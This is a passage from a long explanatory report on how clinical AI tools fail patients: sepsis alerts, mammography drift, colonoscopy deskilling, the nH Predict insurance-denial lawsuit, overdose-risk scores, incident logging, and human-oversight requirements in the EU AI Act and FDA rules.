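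### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

A sepsis model can look accurate in an audit even when its alerts only repeat what doctors already suspect. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose that at 10:00 a doctor finds a surgical patient confused and breathing fast, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the model recalculates using that order and raises an alert. At 14:00 the patient's kidneys begin to fail and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. An audit that compares the time of the alert with the time she met the definition credits the model with almost four hours' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

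Low scores from a model that relies on antibiotic orders to detect sepsis do more harm than good. If nobody has suspected sepsis in a patient, she has no antibiotic order, so her score stays low. A doctor who is reassured by that score is treating her own failure to order antibiotics as evidence that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version for this by counting only the scores before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to detect sepsis). The AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, so the new model seems to detect something that clinicians have not yet acted on. The old version failed this test. But the new version's warning times got shorter. In Oregon, the median fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4, and at least a quarter of the correct alerts gave practically no lead time.

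A different gap in the data matters more for patients who go without care. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. It therefore counted patients with untreated sepsis as free of it and their low scores as correct, so the 60% sensitivity leaves out everyone whom both the model and the clinicians missed. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also affects other large studies that identify sepsis automatically from records.

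The score also looks more accurate over a whole hospital stay than at any given moment. In Michigan, the typical patient had 93 scores, and the model got credit if any one of them crossed the threshold in time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each stay counted once. When each score counted separately, the AUC was 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

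Wong and colleagues found that when patients were within four hours of meeting the definition, only 25% to 44% of their scores were above the threshold. A nurse who sees a single low score at the start of a shift therefore has only weak evidence that the patient is safe for the next few hours.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether low scores delayed anyone's treatment, or whether the alerts saved lives. A hospital could study delays by running a new model on records from before the model was introduced, then comparing how quickly patients with sepsis and a low score got antibiotics before and after. If treatment took longer once staff could see the low scores, false reassurance would be a likely cause. The comparison would leave out patients who never got treatment.

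### When a threshold stops fitting

A model's error rate can change even if nobody alters the software, because patients, equipment or clinical habits change. Researchers call this drift. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report finding drift within two weeks of starting a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS screening sites in London. The AI's results did not affect any woman's care. The team, which included Google staff, had chosen the AI's thresholds using mammograms from around 2016, and the trial run began in late 2023.

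At one of the two screening services, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, it would have recalled 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues raised the thresholds to bring the software's recall rates within two percentage points of the human reader's. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the software still missed that target at the second service.

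The software still ranked women by risk about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts, so the main problem was the threshold. New equipment probably contributed, because in the older mammograms the software had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

This drift produced too many recalls, which a clinic notices quickly. If the newer machine had lowered the scores instead, the software would have recalled fewer women and missed more cancers, and a busy service could have mistaken the drop in recalls for an improvement.

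Kelly and colleagues relied mainly on the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. The final answer takes years and can look very different. In an earlier part of the study, with 115,973 women, the software's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers counted only cancers found at that screening round. When they added cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, it was 54%. (The first human reader's was 44% on the same measure, and many of the later cancers may have been invisible at the time.)

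### Monitoring the patients called clear

To monitor a model's misses, a hospital must first keep every output, including low scores, with the software version and threshold in use at the time. Clinicians can then review a random sample of patients the model did not flag, without seeing the scores. Mixing in some flagged patients keeps the reviewers from guessing the model's output. For sepsis, reviewers should also look for untreated infections, which automatic counts leave out.

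At the Michigan threshold, about 2% of visits without an alert involved sepsis, so a sample of 500 would contain about ten missed cases. Reviewing 500 visits is manageable, but a sample that size can reliably detect only a large change. If the hospital acted whenever reviewers found 17 or more missed cases, about 3% of samples would trigger action by chance even if the model had not changed. If the model's sensitivity fell from 60% to 50%, only about one sample in eight would reach 17. With a sample of 5,000 and a limit set to give the same false-alarm rate, the hospital would detect that fall about two times in three.

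Later diagnoses can reveal cases that reviewers missed. For cancer, the hospital can link its list of cleared patients to a cancer registry, as proposed for DERM's discharges. It shouldn't rely on its own files, because Kelly and colleagues found that local records of interval cancers could be incomplete and used national figures to fill the gaps. For sepsis, the hospital could start with patients who had no alert and then died or moved to intensive care, though this would find only the worst outcomes.

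The hospital should also repeat these checks for each group of patients the model might serve badly, but the results for small groups will remain unclear for a long time. Among the 115,973 women, 1,132 had mixed ethnicity, and only 21 of them had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a firm conclusion about one group requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which they equate to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations looks too low, because at the rate in their own London run, with 73 cancers in 9,266 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

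Because these checks are slow, the hospital also needs a fast one, such as the share of patients the model flags each week. This share will vary by chance, as it did from week to week in London, so the limits set on it should allow for some variation. There should be both an upper and a lower limit, because a sudden fall in alerts can mean that the model has started to miss patients.

The hospital should also name a person who can switch the model off when a result crosses a limit, without waiting for a committee or the vendor, and a deputy for nights and holidays. That person may still find the decision hard. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

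### Colonoscopy after AI

When a model is switched off, clinicians have to do the work themselves again, and they may have lost some of their skill or the habit of using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer.

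In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This means they found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

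The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. But the doctors' workload may have risen less than the count implies, because the count leaves out the screening work that had stopped. A change in the type of patient seems at least as plausible an explanation for the lower detection.

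On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although that difference could be chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the software should have brought the rate back towards its old level or above it. The low rate with AI suggests that adenomas may have been less common among the new patients, or that something else affected every colonoscopy.

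The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Unusually high rates often drop back toward the average, so some of this decline might have happened anyway.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory test, so the levels in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

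| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the results don't rule out a fall of about five points, and so some loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors spent well over a year in the study and were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

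A Japanese study of 53 doctors over three years is also fairly reassuring. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Three years of practice could likewise have masked some harm.

The studies may conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks that they may have changed their habits. A habit of waiting for the software to mark a growth is as harmful to a patient on an AI-free day as a loss of skill, but a hospital might be able to correct a habit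 faster.

### Outages and withdrawal

If that explanation is right, a sudden outage is riskier than a planned withdrawal. During an outage, doctors who expect the software's help have to work without it that same day, much like the Polish doctors on AI-free days. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, lists cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems as possible causes of an outage.

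At the London sites, the software finished reading a mammogram in about 18 minutes, while the first human reader took about two days, so a brief outage need not affect anyone. Sepsis is more urgent. If a ward loses its sepsis alerts, nurses need to start checking every patient for signs of sepsis immediately, and the ward needs a way to tell them that the alerts have stopped. Otherwise, they may take the lack of alerts to mean that no patient has sepsis.

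A service also needs enough staff to cover a long outage or the withdrawal of the software. Kelly and colleagues calculated that if Google's software replaced the second reader in breast screening, people would do 133,943 initial readings instead of 249,916 for the women in their study. If a service cut its staff to match and then had to withdraw the software, the remaining readers would face 87% more readings, offset only slightly by having fewer disagreements to settle. Services often want the software because they can't recruit radiologists, and those services would struggle to find them during a failure. They could keep some second readers in regular work, for example by having them do the monitoring reviews.

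Regular practice without AI seems sensible but may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. AI-free sessions also have a drawback, since inexperienced doctors in Norway found polyps in more patients with the software on. The sessions are more useful as a test. A hospital that measures unaided detection before it installs a model, and again every few months, will know whether its doctors are getting worse at working without AI.

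When a hospital finds that a model has been wrongly clearing patients, it also has to trace them. If it kept the original scores, it can apply a corrected threshold and list the patients whose scores now count as suspicious. Suppose a model cleared 10,000 women over six months and the corrected threshold flags 300 of them. Radiologists could reread those 300 mammograms within days and call back any woman who needs more tests. Without the scores, the hospital would have to run the software again on every image or reread all 10,000.

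This works only if the original data contained the sign of disease. Software that rated the bus driver low-risk would do so again if given the same record. To find patients like him, the practice would have to search for people with a low score and a persistent cough, then ask them to come in.

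## Lawsuits, incident reports and clinicians' own accounts

A hospital that keeps its model's scores can trace the patients whom the model wrongly cleared. It is harder for patients to trace an error when their insurer holds the prediction. The best-documented dispute of this kind is over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days an older American will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

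The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. These plans cover more than half of people on Medicare, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The government pays the insurers mostly a fixed amount per member, so they save money when a stay is short.

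### From a prediction to a last day of payment

The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, makes nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a new patient will need care by comparing her with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Such an estimate could help a family prepare a bedroom or a nursing home plan its beds. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, describes the tool as an aid to this kind of planning and says that only medical directors decide coverage, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

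In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described a different use of an algorithm, in articles listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, having concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Ross and Herman report that more than a year later a federal judge called this decision speculative at best and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

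That ruling covers one patient, and her insurer was not UnitedHealth. But it establishes that the payments stopped too soon, and the match between the two dates strongly suggests that the prediction played a part.

A prediction that is right on average can still be a bad deadline for ending payment. Suppose ten patients look alike to a model and need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 17, 19, 21, 24 and 29 days of care. The average is 17 days, so the model predicts 17 for each patient. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, four patients lose a total of 25 days of care.

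Retraining the model on these stays could then make its next predictions worse. If none of the four patients can pay for more days, the ten recorded stays will average 14.5 days, and the retrained model would predict 14.5 days for the next ten patients. The same loop occurred in the earlier ECMO example, where the model learned from cases of withheld treatment that such patients die. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may never show whether this happened with nH Predict, because the court has not required the company to hand over the tool's data or source code.

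### A target of one per cent

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), STAT also reported that naviHealth told its case managers to aim to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. Some employees argued that particular patients needed longer stays, but the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

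For a prediction of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about 4 hours. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager could not keep anyone a day longer than predicted. If it applied to the average of her patients, she could give one of them four more days only by sending others home early. Either way, the target leaves little room for the differences among the ten invented patients, who needed from 8 to 29 days.

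Automation bias doesn't explain all of these cases. The radiologists who dropped their suspicions in the experiments seem to have believed the software, at least a little. Some of naviHealth's employees thought the prediction was wrong, said so, and were overruled. A commit-first design would have recorded their opinion without changing the result, and a better explanation of the prediction would not have helped them. The physician reviewers may have trusted the algorithm, or they may have felt the same pressure as everyone else. A more promising safeguard would be to keep the treating clinician's date unless a doctor with no target to meet overrules it.

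None of the participants in the experiments faced discipline for disagreeing with the model, so the results may understate how often people follow a wrong prediction at work.

### Where the UnitedHealth lawsuit stands

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he wasn't ready to stop and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the nH Predict algorithm to deny care in violation of its contracts.

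In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the families' claims, but he let two contract claims go ahead. Those claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The families say the company used the nH Predict algorithm instead. A jury could find for them without deciding whether the algorithm's estimates were accurate. It might also find for UnitedHealth if a doctor signed every denial, even if the doctors always agreed with the algorithm.

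The damages the families seek are also indirect. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the claims review they had been promised. Alternatively, it asks for compensation for the breaches of contract themselves. So even a complete victory might not establish how many patients went without care.

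The most informative ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, which settled what UnitedHealth must disclose. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). Those records could show whether the reports about targets are true. The judge left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

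| Claim about nH Predict | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| An insurer stopped paying for Frances Walter's care too soon | A judge ruled so, according to STAT |
| naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 3%, later 1%, of the prediction | STAT reported it; the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce related staff records |
| Physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm | STAT reported it |
| UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to decide coverage | The plaintiffs allege it, UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
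| About 90% of its denials are wrong | The plaintiffs allege it, on the basis of appeals |

Elkins cited *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. In a follow-up letter to UnitedHealthcare in July 2026, the subcommittee said internal documents showed that insurers looked for ways to deny growing shares of this expensive care.

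The company brought in nH Predict and a contractor, naviHealth, at the same time, so either could have raised the denial rate. One comparison suggests it was the contractor. According to UnitedHealth's evidence, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for long-term acute care hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which treat sicker patients than nursing homes do. Yet naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, compared with 14% for nursing homes. This shows that an insurer can refuse a great deal of care without nH Predict, but it doesn't rule out that nH Predict raised the rate for nursing homes, because the other stays cost more and insurers have more reason to refuse them.

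The case is still far from trial. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to add the defence that courts should not second-guess insurance prices filed with a regulator. The court also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until the end of December 2026 to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

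A ruling will come too late to help most of the patients. The front page of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists eight plaintiffs, three of which are estates. Five months later, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace a fourth plaintiff, William Hull, with his executors.

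Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a suit based on nearly the same facts. In another suit, Cigna members allege that the PxDx system let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors meant to check the system could not have read the files. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs want to represent 3 million people.

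### What a 95% reversal rate proves

The most often quoted figure about nH Predict is a 90% error rate. It comes from the plaintiffs, who base it on the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, the 90% figure is based on about two in every 1,000 patients and doesn't measure the error rate among the rest.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, gives better figures. It covers requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, the nursing homes that provide rehabilitation. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers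 reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

These denials kept patients out of a nursing home, whereas Walter and Lokken lost payment partway through a stay. The figures therefore don't measure how well nH Predict estimates length of stay. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* states that naviHealth uses an algorithm for both kinds of decision. However, LeadingAge represents organisations that provide this care, and UnitedHealth disputes that its tool makes either decision.

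Even for admissions, the 95% applies only to people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. The table applies the inspector general's rates to 1,000 denials and shows how much the overall share of wrong denials depends on the 820 that nobody appealed. It assumes that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Wrong denials that an appeal put right |
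|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 171 (100%) |
| 25% | 376 | 171 (45%) |
| 50% | 581 | 171 (29%) |
| 95% | 950 | 171 (18%) |

The same reversal rate could therefore occur whether appeals catch every mistake or fewer than one in five.

An insurer may also reverse a denial without believing it was wrong. KFF points out that an insurer that upholds its denial sends the case to an independent reviewer, and a plan's public quality rating suffers if that reviewer disagrees. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny freely and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals. This can't be the whole explanation, because insurers face the same reviewers over the other two kinds of post-acute care, where they reversed denials much less often. They reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests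 for Long-Term Acute Care*, and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. However, insurers have less to lose by approving a nursing-home stay, which costs traditional Medicare about $16,000 on average, compared with $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay and $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation.

Insurers objected to the findings, as Connole (2026) describes in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*. The inspector general's conclusion that insurers initially refused some patients medically necessary care is fairly modest and seems safe. An insurer that gives way on 19 out of 20 appeals is either making many bad decisions or issuing refusals it isn't prepared to defend, and patients who don't appeal lose out in both cases.

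Finding the true error rate would not cost much. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 200 unappealed denials and estimate the share that was wrong to within about seven percentage points. Medicare's administrators expect to require more detailed data on requests starting in 2027, but counts of denials and appeals won't fill the gap in the table.

### Who manages to appeal

An appeal can restore care, but it relies on the patient to act, as does a GP's advice to return if a cough persists. Based on the inspector general's rates, appeals restored care after 17% of denials.

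Even for patients who won an appeal, the initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many patients pay part of the cost of each additional day in hospital. An insurer that denies one level of care may approve a lower one, such as home visits or outpatient therapy, as the Medicare Rights Center notes. That may not be enough for a patient who lives alone and can't yet reach the bathroom.

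A patient whose coverage is about to end has less time to appeal. Under Medicare's rules, she can get as little as two days' notice, and she must request a fast review by noon on the day before coverage ends. If she stays in the facility and loses the appeal, she must pay for her care after that date. Someone recovering from a broken hip, in pain and perhaps confused, will usually need a relative or staff member to request the review for her. Long-term nursing-home residents may be in the worst position of all. Insurers refused 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% for everyone else.

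Money also affects which cases become known. The families named in the UnitedHealth suit paid about $220,000 between them for care, so they have bills to show a court. A patient who couldn't pay and went home without care has no such bills and is less likely to find a lawyer.

### Overdose-risk scores

With some scores, a high number can lead to a patient going without care. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), uses US prescription records for controlled drugs to calculate scores, including one for overdose risk. Doctors and pharmacists can see these scores before they prescribe or dispense a painkiller.

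In 2021, the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in Wired a woman in hospital with severe pain from endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. On her fourth day, a staff member told her that she would get no more opioids and mentioned the high scores in her chart. Her gynaecologist later dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She came to believe that her scores were high because of her dogs' prescriptions, which the records listed under her name. The article reports one patient's experience, and no court finding supports it.

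The maker says the scores should support a clinician's judgement and never replace it, which is close to what UnitedHealth says about nH Predict. The advice is sound, but it doesn't account for the doctor's incentive to refuse. The patient bears the pain of a refusal, but if the doctor prescribes despite a high score and the patient overdoses, anyone who reads the record can see the score.

Research on the scores leaves open the main question of whether patients with high scores are safer if a doctor refuses to treat their pain. Gerald Cochran and colleagues (2021) compared NarxCare's narcotics score with a standard questionnaire about drug use, to see whether the score could help pharmacists identify people at risk. That comparison tests whether the score identifies risky opioid use, but it can't show how refusing treatment affects patients' safety.

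Even an accurate score would often mislead doctors. Suppose that 1% of patients are heading for an overdose and that a score has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, like the invented model in the earlier table. Of every 10,000 patients, 1,080 would get a high score, and only 90 of them would be in danger. These errors are harder to detect than a false alarm about lung cancer, which a scan can correct. If a doctor refuses the drug to a patient wrongly rated as high-risk, the patient doesn't overdose, so the refusal seems to have worked.

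### Why incident reports seldom mention the model

A safety report on the bus driver's late diagnosis would record that his GP had not requested an X-ray. It would mention the software only if she remembered the low score and thought it mattered.

Safety reports about AI devices often lack the detail needed to tell whether the AI contributed to the problem. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 such reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had received. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 and could not tell in 148. Reporting systems for devices also work best for malfunctions. If a maker promises 90% sensitivity, a model that misses one cancer in ten is performing as promised, so staff may see no fault to report.

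Even Penda's reviewers in Kenya, who could look up the model's advice, couldn't always tell whether the clinician had seen it. Keeping every score is enough to monitor a model's error rate, but an investigator who wants to know whether a score changed a patient's care also needs to know whether the clinician saw it.

| What the log should contain | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| What appeared on the clinician's screen, and when, including the absence of an alert | Did she see a "clear" before she decided? |
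| Her plan before and after she saw it | Did she change her mind? |
| The patient data that the model used | Was a vital fact missing, such as weight loss? |
| Any target, default or written explanation that applied if she disagreed | Was she free to disagree? |
| Who made the final decision, and how long it took | Did anyone really check? |
| The patient's later diagnoses and care, including at other hospitals | Did the patient go without something she needed? |

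An anonymous comment beneath the HEALTH CARE un-covered article illustrates the last three rows. The commenter, who claims to be a nurse working on authorisations for UnitedHealthcare, describes an 80-year-old woman whose therapists recommended a nursing home after a fall. The commenter found that "a machine" had denied the request in less than a minute, with no reason on file, although the request met the company's guidelines. The woman went home, fell again and broke her arm. This is weak evidence, but an investigator with a log like this one could quickly confirm or dismiss the story.

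Logging may make clinicians reluctant to contradict the model, as Bernstein's experiment suggested, because the result stays on record. They may follow the model more if they expect managers or lawyers to search the log. Hospitals would do better to use the log only for safety reviews, and to examine cases where the clinician agreed with the model as closely as cases where they disagreed.

### What clinicians say and what they do

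Clinicians' own accounts can explain why they acted as they did. The naviHealth employees who spoke to STAT described dissent inside the company and a fear of missing the target. Someone reading only a log would have learned that payment ended on the predicted day, but not whether the reviewer trusted the prediction or was afraid to contradict it.

Clinicians' accounts are much less useful for measuring how often clinicians follow a wrong output. In a late 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 61% of physicians said they were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials. Physicians see the denials that reach their patients but usually can't see whether software produced them, so the survey can't show how often it did.

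Stated trust was also a poor guide to behaviour in the experiments by Choudhury, Vinas and their colleagues. Some naviHealth employees were a more extreme example, because they distrusted the prediction and still carried it out. Counting how often doctors depart from the model's score is the way to check a company's claim that they exercise independent judgement, or a doctor's claim that she ignores the score.

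Workload and blame both make reviewers less likely to depart from the prediction. A reviewer who agrees with it can close the file, but one who disagrees has to argue her case. Approving a week that the patient didn't need counts against the reviewer's target, whereas if she ends a stay a week too soon, the patient and family bear the consequences and the reviewer may never hear of it.

Walter's case is good evidence that a prediction can be used as a deadline and that a patient can lose care as a result. It can't show how many people this happened to, because she is known only through an appeal and a journalist. UnitedHealth's records could give a much better idea of the number. If naviHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1% and the last day of payment then moved closer to the prediction, while the patients and the dates their own clinicians recommended stayed the same, the tighter target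 would be the likely reason. The records would also show how many patients left before their clinicians thought they were ready.

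## What laws and safety standards ask of the human overseer

UnitedHealth says that only its medical directors decide coverage. Most rules on medical AI similarly require that a qualified person can review the output and has the final say. This protects a patient only if the reviewer notices that the model is wrong and feels free to say so. Readers in the mammogram experiments often missed the model's errors, and when some of naviHealth's staff noticed errors, the company overruled them.

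### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is required for most software that helps clinicians diagnose disease or choose a treatment. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities that overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each ability with a result from earlier sections.

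| The overseer must be able to | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected performance | British mammogram readers, who didn't know the software's error rates, caught 39% of the cancers it missed, compared with 71% unaided |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower with flawed recommendations than with sound ones |
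| Interpret the output correctly | Clinicians who had confirmed that "the model defers to you" meant "no opinion" still missed more treatments than they did without AI |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Physicians in a mock intensive care unit stopped 83% of dangerous doses, but also 29% of safe ones |
| Stop the system | US hospitals depended too heavily on their sepsis alerts to let researchers test the models silently |

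A developer could probably meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that clinicians who know about automation bias catch more of a model's errors. The power to override an output is more useful, but clinicians use it only once they suspect a mistake. The bus driver's GP, for example, could have ignored the low score but didn't suspect it was wrong.

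Article 14's strictest check applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The article doesn't specify how many people must check a mammogram that software classifies as normal. Vara's rule-out function seems to fit the article badly, because a radiologist can't override a result she never sees. However, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow people to oversee a whole screening site instead of each woman's result.

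Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum time.

A separate duty to train staff already applies, but the EU weakened it in 2026. Developers and hospitals must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. How much protection patients lose is unclear, because the trial of trained physicians couldn't show whether training helps.

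### When Article 14 will apply

Article 14 doesn't yet bind the makers of medical devices. It was due to apply to them from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. The rules for high-risk systems will apply sooner, from 2 December 2027, to some systems outside product law, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare.

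Lawmakers also considered taking medical devices out of most of the Act. The Commission proposed this in December 2025 in a separate bill on device law. The bill would move devices to a part of the Act's annex where the Act would apply "only to a limited extent", according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, thinks the move would have made little difference to developers because device law would have taken over the same requirements (*Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*). In the end, the Omnibus moved only machinery, but the Commission's separate bill could still move medical devices if lawmakers pass it as written.

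Even in 2028, Article 14 may not cover some products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where the Act's duties, possibly including human oversight, can be limited because product law already gives equal protection. Software already on sale before August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same version. Vara's rule-out software, certified in September 2026, could therefore remain exempt for some time if the company doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to put off redesigning a model, even one whose error rate has drifted.

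### The FDA's test of independent review

In the US, whether a clinician can check a piece of software helps determine whether the FDA regulates it at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
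3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

DERM and mammography software would fail the first criterion because they analyse images. A risk score calculated from a GP's records might meet all four.

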